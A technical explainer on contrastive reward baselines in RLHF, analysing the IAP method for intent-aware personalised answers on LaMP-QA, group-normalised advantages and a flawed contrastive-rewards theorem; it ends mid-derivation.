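# Contrastive reward baselines: training language models to beat an answer written without the user's intent

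## How reward training works and why it can favour generic answers

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train language models, the model writes an answer, a second program (the scorer) gives it a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The number usually reflects how good the answer is for the question. A contrastive reward instead depends on how the answer compares with another answer, called the contrastive reward baseline. The baseline is typically an intent-free answer, which a model generates without the step or information that would tie it to the user's purpose. The comparison is meant to discourage generic answers, which would be much the same whoever asked.

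Whether this intuitive idea works depends largely on the calculations in the training loop and on why generic answers earn higher rewards.

### From preferences to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) divides into three stages. First, a model learns to imitate dialogues that people wrote. Second, developers train the scorer on human judgements. Third, the model from the first stage, now called the policy, writes answers, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters based on the scores. Formally, the policy is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a question $x$.

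The scorer is usually a language model too, with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. People find it hard to give an answer an absolute mark, so the training data are comparisons: someone reads two answers to one question and picks the better. The Bradley–Terry model turns comparisons into numbers by assuming that the chance of preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

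$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scorer to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a question leaves this loss unchanged. So a score of this kind has no natural zero, and it means little until one sets it beside the score of something else.

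### From a score to a trained policy

Training then looks for a policy with a high average score. Left to itself it would drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

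The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises it. According to Zheng and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling too early on a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to the kind of text on which the scorer was trained.

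Nobody can compute the expected score over all possible answers, so training samples some and nudges their probabilities. Leaving the penalty aside, the direction of the nudge is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\big(r(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that would make answer $y$ more likely, and the bracket in front sets the size and direction of that change. $b(x)$ is the baseline. Suppose every answer to some question scores between 0.6 and 0.8. With no baseline, training tries to raise the probability of every sampled answer, and the bad ones become less likely only because the good ones get a slightly larger increase. With a baseline of 0.7, training directly lowers the probability of the below-average answers. The difference $r - b$, called the advantage, is how much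 better than expected an answer scored.

A baseline of this sort changes the noise in the estimate but not its average, as long as $b$ depends on the question and not on the answer being evaluated. The main objection to intent-free baselines depends on this condition.

Three algorithms recur in this literature, and for present purposes they differ in how they compute the advantage. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate value model to predict the score to come at each point in the text, and derives the advantage token by token from its predictions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), objects that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train when the scorer marks only the finished answer. GRPO drops it. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, the scorer gives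 them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and every token of answer $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Group normalisation uses the group's own average as the baseline, so an answer's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other answers in the group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is why GRPO tends to use many more samples per question than PPO does. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the training loss, so that the penalty does not affect the advantages.

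Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, a scorer's slight preferences within a group can count as much as its strong ones. If four of five answers get the same score and the fifth scores higher, the fifth gets an advantage of 2 and the others get −0.5, whether the lead was 0.3 or 0.003 (with the standard deviation taken over the five answers).

*DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system built around a variant of GRPO. It uses the same advantage formula but drops the KL penalty and adds a rule for ties. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. DAPO therefore keeps sampling until its batch contains only questions on which some answers succeeded and some failed. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) states the requirement more generally, saying that rewards must differ among the answers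 to each question. In *DAPO*'s trials on competition mathematics, this filter was the last of several changes and raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change, so whole-group ties evidently hinder training. However, the filter does not separate two tied answers in a group whose other scores vary.

### Personalised questions and how LaMP-QA marks them

The case for contrastive baselines comes from personalised question answering, where, unlike in competition mathematics, two people can ask the same question and need different answers. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as using a question and a profile of the user's past activity to write an answer that covers what matters to that user. An accurate answer can still fail at this task if it covers the wrong things.

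Salemi and Zamani (2025) built the main benchmark, *LaMP-QA*, from posts on the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. Each post has a title, usually phrased as a question, and a longer description of the asker's situation. The title serves as the question and the description as the narrative, which the answering model is not given. The asker's earlier posts, often a hundred or more, make up the profile.

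A language model then reads the narrative and extracts the points this asker wanted covered, which form the user-specific rubric. In one example, a parent asks how to introduce English to a toddler later than planned. According to the narrative, the family already speaks two other languages, the pandemic closed the daycare where the boy was going to learn English, and the parent fears he will feel left out. The rubric has seven points, including the bilingual home, the fear of falling behind, and whether 21 months is too old for a third language. None of these appears in the question. Human annotators rated a sample of 100 rubrics at 4.9 out of 5 for how well they matched the narratives.

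To mark an answer, a judging model (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters) takes the rubric points one at a time. For each it receives the question, the narrative, the answer and the point, and gives 0 if the answer does not cover the point, 1 if it covers it somewhat and 2 if it covers it very well. Halving each mark puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average over points is the rubric score:

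$$R(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\text{mark}_j(y)}{2}, \qquad \text{mark}_j(y) \in \{0,1,2\}.$$

Salemi and Zamani tried simpler schemes first. When they asked the same judge to pick the better of two answers, swapping the order of the answers changed its choice in 78% of cases. A single overall score agreed with human raters on 58% of 100 test pairs. The point-by-point score was the best of the three schemes, but it still agreed on only 73%.

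Two properties of the score matter for generic answers. First, it is coarse. A question with $m$ points has only $2m+1$ possible scores, and the roughly 24,000 training questions have about three points each, which gives about seven possible scores. (Test questions have about five points.) Second, the score measures only coverage. Salemi and Zamani chose this because askers may leave needs out of their narratives, and an answer should not lose marks for failing to cover unstated needs. But an answer also loses no marks for including material the user had no use for.

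Their own tests suggest how well an impersonal answer can score. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.416 with the question alone and 0.428 when it also had relevant entries from the asker's profile. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.468 and 0.471, and both models did slightly worse with the profile on lifestyle questions. Google's Gemma 2 gained much more, rising from 0.327 to 0.400. The small gains are more likely to mean that the models made poor use of the profiles than that the rubric barely separates personal answers from impersonal ones. Adding a planning step, in which a trained model first predicts what the asker cares about, raised Qwen2.5 to 0.453 and GPT-4o-mini to 0.534, so the rubric can reward personalisation.

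### When the scorer pools everyone's preferences

Why would training on a score produce generic answers at all? One cause lies in the data behind an ordinary scorer. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to comparisons from many people, treats the chance that $y$ beats $y'$ as an average over the population:

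$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x, h)\big],$$

where $h$ stands for a user. Their example is a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which pleases 51% of people, or mix the two answers in proportion, which disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that knows who is asking can please them all.

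They express the loss as a game. Let $\bar z(h)$ be the probability that user $h$ prefers $y$ to $y'$. If the player must choose an answer before learning who the user is, the best available expected reward is the right-hand side below. If the player chooses afterwards, it is the left-hand side:

$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\max(\bar z(h),\, 1-\bar z(h))\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}_h[\bar z(h)],\; 1-\mathbb{E}_h[\bar z(h)]\big).$$

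The same holds for any number of answers. If $u_h(y)$ is the value of answer $y$ to user $h$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\max_y u_h(y)\big] \;\ge\; \max_y \mathbb{E}_h\big[u_h(y)\big],$$

because whatever single answer one picks for everybody, each user's own favourite is worth at least as much to that user. The two sides are equal when one answer suits everyone best.

With more than two answers to choose from, one can be a generic compromise. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who both ask "Should I change my job?" One wants help comparing options, and the other wants to understand why work has become so unsatisfying. We'll call them Ana and Tom and assign invented values to three possible answers.

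| Answer | Value to Ana | Value to Tom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of her options | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Diagnosis of the dissatisfaction | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| General list of pros and cons | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Choosing an answer for each user separately yields 0.9 on average. If both users must get the same answer, the best choice is the list, which yields 0.6 and is neither user's favourite.

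A scorer is trained on choices rather than these values, but the result is the same. Suppose Ana and Tom each choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Ana prefers the list to the comparison 43% of the time and Tom 60%, so the list wins about 51% of the pooled choices. By symmetry, it also wins about 51% against the diagnosis. A scorer that fits these figures scores the list about 0.05 higher than either specialised answer. In a group of five with one list and four specialised answers, group normalisation turns this small lead into an advantage of 2 for the list and −0.5 for each of the others. Giving the policy Ana's profile does not help, since the reward for each answer is the same whoever asked.

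How much this matters depends on how often people disagree. Barreto and colleagues show that where people agree, a scorer that ignores identity is often the better choice, since it can need less data to reach the same accuracy. But disagreement is not hard to find. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,985 user profiles from cases where an individual's choice went against the community's consensus.

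### When a generic and a specific answer tie

Pooling cannot explain generic answers on LaMP-QA, because each rubric there comes from the person who asked the question. Amirizaniani and colleagues, who train on that benchmark, instead attribute these answers to the lack of a contrast in the reward, without which the model "has no reason to prefer a personalized answer" over a generic one with an equal score.

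Such ties are easy to construct. Suppose Ana's rubric has three points: the offers open to her, her savings, and the effect on her family. A general list of pros and cons earns marks of 2, 1 and 1. A more tailored answer covers the offers and savings very well but omits her family, and earns 2, 2 and 0. Both total 4 out of 6, a rubric score of 0.67. Amirizaniani and colleagues sample five answers per question, so suppose the other three total 3, 2 and 2. The mean score is then 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.15. The list and the tailored answer each receive an advantage of 1.12, so training reinforces them equally. DAPO's filter keeps the group because its scores are not all the same.

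When a generic answer and a tailored one earn the same score, a model that began by favouring generic answers will tend to keep favouring them. Moving probability from one tied answer to the other doesn't change the expected score. It changes only the KL penalty, which is smallest when the two answers keep the proportions they had in the reference model. If the reference model writes nine generic lists for every tailored answer, the best policy under the penalised objective also writes nine to one. Without the penalty, the ratio is free to drift, and the more common answer can widen its lead because it is sampled, and so reinforced, more often.

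If the rubric lists everything Ana cares about and weighs it correctly, the two answers are equally good for her and should tie. The tie is a problem only if the tailored answer is better in some way the score misses. This is plausible on LaMP-QA, because narratives are incomplete, three marks per point is a coarse scale, and padding is not penalised. Cruder scorers produce even more ties. When Salemi and Zamani replaced their judge with a version of only half a billion parameters, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.94, which leaves very little room for one answer to beat another. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), who use GRPO on open-ended writing, likewise report in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* that common text-similarity measures give similar scores to clearly better and clearly worse answers.

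The two causes need different fixes. A pooled scorer ranks the generic answer first and lacks the information to do otherwise. A scorer that gives both answers the same score may have all the information about the user and still need something extra to separate the answers.

### What "intent-free score" can mean

That something extra is supposed to come from subtracting an intent-free score, and the phrase can refer to either of two quantities.

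A baseline can mean the score of another answer. A model writes an answer $\bar y$ without the user's intent, and the scorer marks it against the user's rubric as usual. The policy's answers should score higher than $\bar y$. With one such answer per question, every answer in the group is compared with the same score, which makes it a per-question baseline.

"Baseline" can also mean the score that the same answer $y$ gets from a scorer that lacks the user's intent. The scorer marks $y$ twice, once with the intent in its input and once without, and the reward is the first score minus the second. This baseline is answer-dependent because each answer has its own.

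The two ways of subtracting a baseline can give different results for Ana. Suppose a weaker comparison of options is worth 0.6 to her and 0.1 to Tom, while the list is worth 0.6 to both. Suppose also that a scorer with no information about the user gives each answer its average value, so the comparison gets 0.35 and the list 0.60. If the intent-free answer is itself a list of pros and cons, it scores 0.6, and subtracting that from the scores of Ana's two answers leaves them tied at zero. Subtracting each answer's own score without the intent breaks the tie, leaving the comparison at 0.25 and the list at zero.

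Amirizaniani and colleagues use the score of another answer, written by the frozen reference model, and "intent-free score" is the best term for it. The answer is intent-free only in the sense that the reference model does not spell out the user's likely intents before replying, as the policy does. Both models answer from the same input $x$, which Amirizaniani and colleagues define as the question together with its narrative, the user's own account of the situation. Salemi and Zamani, by contrast, hide the narrative from the answering model.

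## The view that an answer should have to beat an intent-free one

Amirizaniani and colleagues built the intent-free score into a training system called IAP (intent-aware personalisation). By intent they mean the "why" behind a question, as distinct from its wording. Ana and Tom both ask whether to change jobs, and a model that answers immediately never has to decide which of their two problems it is solving. IAP makes the model write down its guess at the user's intent before it answers. It then rewards the answer partly by comparing it with what the starting model writes without making that guess.

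The argument for the comparison is that generic and tailored answers can get the same rubric score. The score measures how many of the user's points an answer covers, but not whether the model tailored the answer to this user or listed what people usually want to know. A frozen model therefore writes a deliberately generic answer, and the policy is rewarded for writing a better one. Amirizaniani and colleagues say this creates "a lower bound, that the reward must exceed".

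The design also doesn't require anyone to label answers as generic or specific. The baseline adapts to the question. The intent-free answer will be good and hard to beat when everyone needs much the same answer, but it will tend to miss some of what the user wanted when people's needs vary. Because the reference model is frozen, the policy can't make the target easier by writing worse intent-free answers, as it could if it supplied its own baseline during training.

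Amirizaniani and colleagues cite two forerunners for the contrast. PrLM, a 2025 system, reasons over a user's retrieved records. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to combine reasoning with searches of the user's history.

### One training step

For each question, IAP goes through five stages.

1. The policy writes five outputs. Each has four tagged parts in a fixed order: some thinking, a list of the user's likely intents, more thinking in the light of that list, and the answer. The token budget is 2,048, of which the intents may take up 400. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
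2. The reference model writes one answer to the same input without the intent part.
3. The scorer marks all six answers against the user's rubric. With about three points per training question, that comes to around 18 judgements, three of which are for the baseline.
4. A formula combines each of the policy's five rubric scores with its comparison to the intent-free answer.
5. The DAPO algorithm converts the five rewards into advantages and updates the policy.

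Every token in an output, including the thinking and the intents, gets the same advantage, so a guess about Ana becomes more likely if the answer that followed it did well. IAP doesn't grade the intents themselves, so it needs no data on what users' intents really were. The drawback is that the feedback is not very detailed. Qiu and colleagues object that the model can learn little from a single number for a whole output about which of its choices covered which point.

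The update in the last stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of output $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the output. The clipping removes any incentive to push this ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ in one update. IAP sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 and keeps a small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), which the original DAPO drops.

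The clipping limit affects unusual wording more than common wording. *DAPO* gives the example of a rare token with a probability of 0.01 and a common one with a probability of 0.9. With a limit of 0.2, training gives no further reward for raising the rare token's probability past 0.012, while the common token's probability can rise to 1. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 0.28, whereas Amirizaniani and colleagues give only one value, 0.2. If a model starts out writing general answers, its specific phrases are the rare ones, and a limit of 0.2 slows the rise in their probability.

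If the reference model is given the user's narrative, as Amirizaniani and colleagues' definition of the input implies, its input includes details about Ana's savings and family, so its "generic" answer may already be quite personal. The reference model also stays fixed while the policy improves, so later in training the policy can beat it just by getting better at covering rubric points.

### The reward formula

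Write $R(y)$ for the rubric score of an answer, as before, and $\bar y$ for the intent-free answer. The reward is

$$r_{\text{IAP}}(y) = R(y) - \lambda\Big[\mathrm{sim}(y,\bar y) + \max\big(0,\; R(\bar y) - R(y)\big)\Big] - \ell(y).$$

The expression in square brackets is the contrast, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The first part of the contrast measures how closely the answer resembles the intent-free one. The second part, the shortfall, is how far the answer's rubric score falls below the intent-free score. The last term, $\ell(y)$, penalizes stating the intents at excessive length.

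The similarity measure is BERTScore. It uses a language model to represent each token as a vector that reflects its context, pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarities of the pairs. Two answers that make the same points in different words can therefore get a high score.

Amirizaniani and colleagues describe their reward as subtracting the intent-free signal, but it isn't plain subtraction. That would be $R(y) - R(\bar y)$, which rises steadily as the answer improves and passes through zero at the baseline. In IAP the effect of the intent-free score depends on which side of it the answer falls:

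$$r_{\text{IAP}}(y) = \begin{cases} R(y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y,\bar y) - \ell(y) & \text{if } R(y) \ge R(\bar y),\\[4pt] (1+\lambda)R(y) - \lambda R(\bar y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(y,\bar y) - \ell(y) & \text{if } R(y) < R(\bar y).\end{cases}$$

An answer that matches or beats the baseline, which is the starting model's own intent-free attempt, keeps its rubric score as its reward, with no adjustment for the baseline's score. Below the baseline, each lost mark lowers the reward by $1+\lambda$ times the usual amount. The formula therefore adds a penalty for answers that score below the baseline, but no matching bonus for a large lead. A tie is enough to avoid the penalty, even though the baseline is described as a bound that the reward "must exceed".

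Requiring an answer to beat an intent-free one is a reasonable way to discourage wrong guesses about intent. If the policy guesses Ana's intents wrongly and writes a worse answer than it would have written without guessing, it receives an extra penalty. However, this penalty can never apply to questions where the reference model covers nothing.

### What happens when two answers tie

The argument for the contrast was about answers with equal rubric scores, and the shortfall does nothing for those. Two answers with the same $R(y)$ have the same shortfall, whether they both beat the baseline, match it or miss it. Only the similarity term can prefer the specific answer to the generic one. (The length penalty may also separate them, but only according to how long the model spent describing the user's intents.)

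In Ana's group of answers, the general list and the tailored answer both score 0.67. Suppose the intent-free answer is another general list that also scores 0.67, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and no answer incurs a length penalty. The rewards below use invented but plausible similarities.

| Answer | Rubric score | Similarity to the intent-free answer | Shortfall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General list | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.19 |
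| Tailored answer | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Weaker answer | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.17 | −0.03 |

The tailored answer now leads by 0.04, entirely because of the similarity column. This lead provides the previously missing reason to prefer the tailored answer, and group normalisation can turn even a small lead into a noticeable difference in advantage.

However, the similarity term rewards an answer for differing from the intent-free one, which only sometimes makes it more specific to Ana. The reference model can read her narrative, so it might write a tailored answer about her offers and savings. If the policy's tailored answer then had a similarity of 0.95 and its general list 0.87, their rewards would swap and training would favour the list. An answer could also lower its similarity by including material on a topic Ana doesn't care about, since the rubric doesn't penalise padding. So the tie-break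 helps only to the extent that intent-free answers are generic and that answers which differ from them are usually more specific to the user.

The strength of the similarity term depends on how BERTScore values are scaled. In principle they can run from −1 to 1, but *BERTScore* (2019) reports that in practice they fall in a much narrower range. To correct for this, it estimates a floor $b$ by averaging the scores of a million pairs of random sentences, then rescales each score to $(\text{score}-b)/(1-b)$. *BERTScore* notes that this makes the scores easier to read and doesn't change how they rank texts.

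In a sum like IAP's reward, though, rescaling matters because it can make a term that looks like a tie-breaker outweigh the rubric. On a question with three rubric points, the smallest nonzero difference in rubric score is one mark, or 0.17. In Ana's example the raw similarities differ by 0.08, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 2 before similarity could outweigh a mark. Rescaling with a floor of 0.85 increases that difference to 0.53, so any $\lambda$ above about 0.31 is enough. At the weight of 0.5 used above, the policy would get a higher reward by giving up a mark on Ana's rubric to sound less like the reference model.

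### Results on six models

Amirizaniani and colleagues trained three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma3-12B and Mistral-Small-24B, from the French company Mistral. They used each in a base version and in an instruction-tuned version, which has had extra training to follow requests. Each run took 200 steps with a batch size of 512. They then compared IAP on LaMP-QA's test questions with four alternatives:

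- the untrained model, with no information about the user;
- the untrained model with a prompt that tells it to infer the intent for itself;
- the untrained model with a prompt that includes the intents IAP had predicted;
- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model writes five answers per question and learns to imitate the one with the highest rubric score.

These are the rubric scores averaged over the benchmark's three domains.

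| Model | No personalisation | Told to infer intent | Given IAP's intents | Fine-tuning | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.402 | 0.409 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.416 | 0.419 | 0.421 | 0.419 | 0.457 |
| Gemma3-12B, instruction-tuned | 0.546 | 0.538 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.579 |
| Gemma3-12B, base | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.575 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, instruction-tuned | 0.519 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.540 | 0.595 |
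| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 0.526 | 0.546 | 0.555 | 0.568 | 0.607 |

IAP has the best average on every model. Its lead over the best alternative is about 0.04, or roughly 7.5% in relative terms. A test question has about five points and ten available marks, so the lead amounts to one extra mark on about two questions in five.

The results by domain show IAP's score first and the best alternative in brackets.

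| Model | Arts & Entertainment | Lifestyle & Personal Development | Society & Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.353 (0.316) | 0.472 (0.431) | 0.524 (0.480) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.363 (0.322) | 0.489 (0.466) | 0.518 (0.484) |
| Gemma3-12B, instruction-tuned | 0.477 (0.429) | 0.593 (0.598) | 0.667 (0.629) |
| Gemma3-12B, base | 0.461 (0.423) | 0.622 (0.614) | 0.643 (0.615) |
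| Mistral-Small-24B, instruction-tuned | 0.481 (0.416) | 0.651 (0.588) | 0.654 (0.616) |
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 0.492 (0.436) | 0.665 (0.625) | 0.663 (0.643) |

IAP wins 17 of the 18 comparisons, 15 of them at a significance threshold of 0.01. The exception is the instruction-tuned Gemma3-12B on lifestyle questions, where the prompt containing IAP's intents does slightly better. The untrained model with no personalisation also scores slightly higher than IAP on those questions, 0.595 to 0.593, though the difference is small enough to be noise. The untrained model answering directly is close to how the reference model writes the baseline, so in this domain 200 steps of training left the policy no better than the baseline it was trained to beat.

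In the "given IAP's intents" column, handing the intents to an untrained model adds at most 0.03 over no personalisation, and nothing on the instruction-tuned Gemma3-12B. We would expect a much larger gain if the intents held the key information about the user. Amirizaniani and colleagues conclude that intents work best as part of the model's own thinking, which fits with the trained models doing very badly when the intents are removed at test time. Much of the gain may also simply come from reinforcement learning on a rubric score. We can't tell from the main table, because IAP differs from fine-tuning in its training algorithm, its intent step and its contrast all at once. The evidence for the contrast alone is a separate trial in which all six models scored lower without it.

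Amirizaniani and colleagues also sorted the test questions by how many intents the model had listed. For every model, scores were highest with one or two intents, lower with three or four, and lowest with five or more. Their explanation is that an answer is harder to write when it must serve more intents. That seems right but incomplete, because the model determined the number of intents itself and may list more when a question is vague or hard. So the pattern isn't evidence that a shorter list would have improved any particular answer.

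### How far to trust the lead

The headline figures are probably a little too favourable to IAP, because Amirizaniani and colleagues chose the group size using the same scores that the main table reports (apart from one Gemma cell, which differs between the two tables). They tried groups of three, five and seven answers, and used five for the main experiments because it gave the best average on all six models. With seven answers, IAP still beats every alternative on average, but its lead shrinks to less than 0.01 on three of the six models. With three answers, it loses on the base Qwen model (0.396 against 0.421) and the instruction-tuned Gemma (0.522 against 0.546).

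The drop from five answers to seven is also strange, because a larger group gives a better estimate of the average score and should help or at worst make no difference. Amirizaniani and colleagues suggest that larger groups bring in extra variance. The drop could also be noise if scores vary by a few hundredths from one training run to the next, which would be about as much as IAP's typical lead.

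A more basic uncertainty is what the models could see at test time. If IAP had the narrative and its competitors didn't, the comparison would be badly unfair, since the rubric comes straight out of the narrative. The scores suggest otherwise. Qiu and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen2.5-7B the narrative and the rubric points, and it covered every point fully on 62% of training questions. IAP's Qwen models average about 0.45, which is what Salemi and Zamani got from their planning method using the user's earlier posts and no narrative. Moreover, the "no personalisation" results for the base Qwen model are identical, to four decimal places in every domain, to those that Salemi and Zamani published for the instruction-tuned version answering from the question alone. (So the two Qwen labels may be the wrong way round.)

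If the models saw only the question at test time, IAP is in one way more impressive, since it matches a method that had ten of the user's earlier posts to work from. But a model that sees only the question can't tell Ana from Tom. It can still learn what people who ask about changing jobs tend to care about, and cover more of it. The improvement would then be a better answer for the average asker, which is roughly what the contrast was meant to discourage.

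### A second team's attempt

Qiu and colleagues compared their own method with IAP on four models. Their version of IAP included the contrast and the length penalty, but it did give the models some information about the user, the ten most relevant of the asker's earlier posts.

| Model | No personalisation | Fine-tuning | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.398 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.422 | 0.444 | 0.484 |
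| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.443 | 0.459 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.501 | 0.523 | 0.500 |

IAP beats fine-tuning by 0.04 on the two Qwen2.5 models, the same margin as in the original paper. It does worse than fine-tuning on the other two models, and Qiu and colleagues call it "unstable". The Qwen3-4B result is the hardest to reconcile with the view. After training, the model scored the same on average as it had with no training and no information about the user. It improved on arts questions, from 0.325 to 0.399, and got worse on society questions, from 0.590 to 0.533. Qiu and colleagues had a rival method to promote, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to settings that they may not have tuned for each model. Still, penalising a model for scoring below an intent-free answer evidently doesn't guarantee that it will score above one after training.

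Their own method, GRASP, has no intent-free baseline. A frozen copy of the model reads the user's narrative and rubric, and the policy, which sees neither, learns to match the copy's predictions token by token. GRASP outscored IAP on all four models, scoring 0.536 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.618 on Qwen3-4B. In one example, training raised the probability of the word "cat" after "Given your" from 0.00004 to 0.87, while more generic continuations became less likely. So a model can learn to prefer specific wording without an intent-free baseline if the rubric mentions the specifics and the training signal passes them on. Amirizaniani and colleagues' argument applies to the remaining cases, where both answers get the same rubric score.

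## The view that every reward should be measured against a reference answer

Amirizaniani and colleagues use a comparison answer to discourage generic answers. Other RLHF work uses one to make training less sensitive to the scorer's mistakes. In that work, the starting model writes the comparison answer as it normally would, with no information deliberately withheld.

The first argument for a reference answer is that scores have no natural zero. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO can learn different policies from two scorers whose scores differ only by a constant, even though the scorers agree on every comparison. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same question removes the constant.

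### Contrastive rewards

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, gave the idea a simple form. Before reinforcement learning begins, the starting model writes $k$ answers $\bar y_1, \dots, \bar y_k$ to every training question, and the scorer marks them. During training, each new answer earns its own score minus the average of those marks:

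$$r_{\text{con}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r(x,\bar y_j).$$

PPO then trains on this reward with the usual KL penalty. The comparison adds almost no compute to a training step because the starting model writes its answers in advance.

Shen and colleagues claim five benefits:

- Questions on which the scorer is unreliable count for less.
- If the scorer errs at the same rate everywhere, its errors do not change which policy is best.
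- The policy has an incentive to write answers that differ substantially from the baseline.
- Questions to which good answers are rare count for less, so training spends less effort on badly posed ones.
- The training signal is less noisy.

The last reason is the usual one for subtracting a baseline, and it is sound. The other four come from reading the terms of a theorem.

### Does the theorem hold?

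The theorem simplifies matters by assuming that every answer is either good or bad, that the scorer gives it 1 or 0, and that there is only one baseline answer $\bar y$. Let $c_0$ be the chance that the scorer passes a bad answer and $c_1$ the chance that it fails a good one. Let $r^*$ be the true quality of the policy's answer. If the two scores are independent once $r^*$ is known, the theorem states that

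$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y) - r(\bar y)\big] = (1-c_0-c_1)\cdot \Pr\big(r(y)\neq r(\bar y)\big)\cdot\big(2\Pr(r^*=1)-1\big).$$

Shen and colleagues interpret the first factor as a penalty on uncertainty, the second as a reward for departing from the baseline, and the third as an adjustment for difficulty. The robustness claim also depends on the first factor, which becomes a harmless constant if error rates are the same everywhere.

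At the start of training, the policy and the baseline are the same model, so their answers have the same average score and the left side of the formula must be zero. If 80% of the model's answers are good and the scorer never errs, one answer is good and the other bad 32% of the time, and only then do the two scores differ. The right side is then $1 \times 0.32 \times 0.6$, or about 0.19. Two independent samples from one model satisfy the theorem's assumption, so the theorem is false.

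The formula can give the wrong sign. If the policy writes good answers 40% of the time and the baseline model 10%, a perfect scorer gives the policy an average lead of 0.3. The formula gives −0.08, because fewer than half of the policy's answers are good.

The mistake is in the appendix. To find the chance that the baseline answer passes, the proof splits into cases where the two scores agree and where they differ. When they agree, the baseline answer passes exactly when the policy's answer does. The proof then uses $1-c_1$, the overall chance that a good answer passes, where it needs the chance given that the scores agree. If each answer independently passes 90% of the time, the scores agree 82% of the time, and when they do, both answers pass about 99% of the time. The proof also writes $c_0$ in one place where it has just derived $c_1$, and it assumes that the scores agree equally often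 whether the policy's answer is good or bad, which doesn't follow from the theorem's condition.

A correct version is short. Let $q$ and $\bar q$ be the proportions of good answers from the policy and the baseline model, and suppose the scorer's error rates are the same for both. The policy's average score is $c_0 + (1-c_0-c_1)\,q$, and subtracting the matching expression for the baseline model gives

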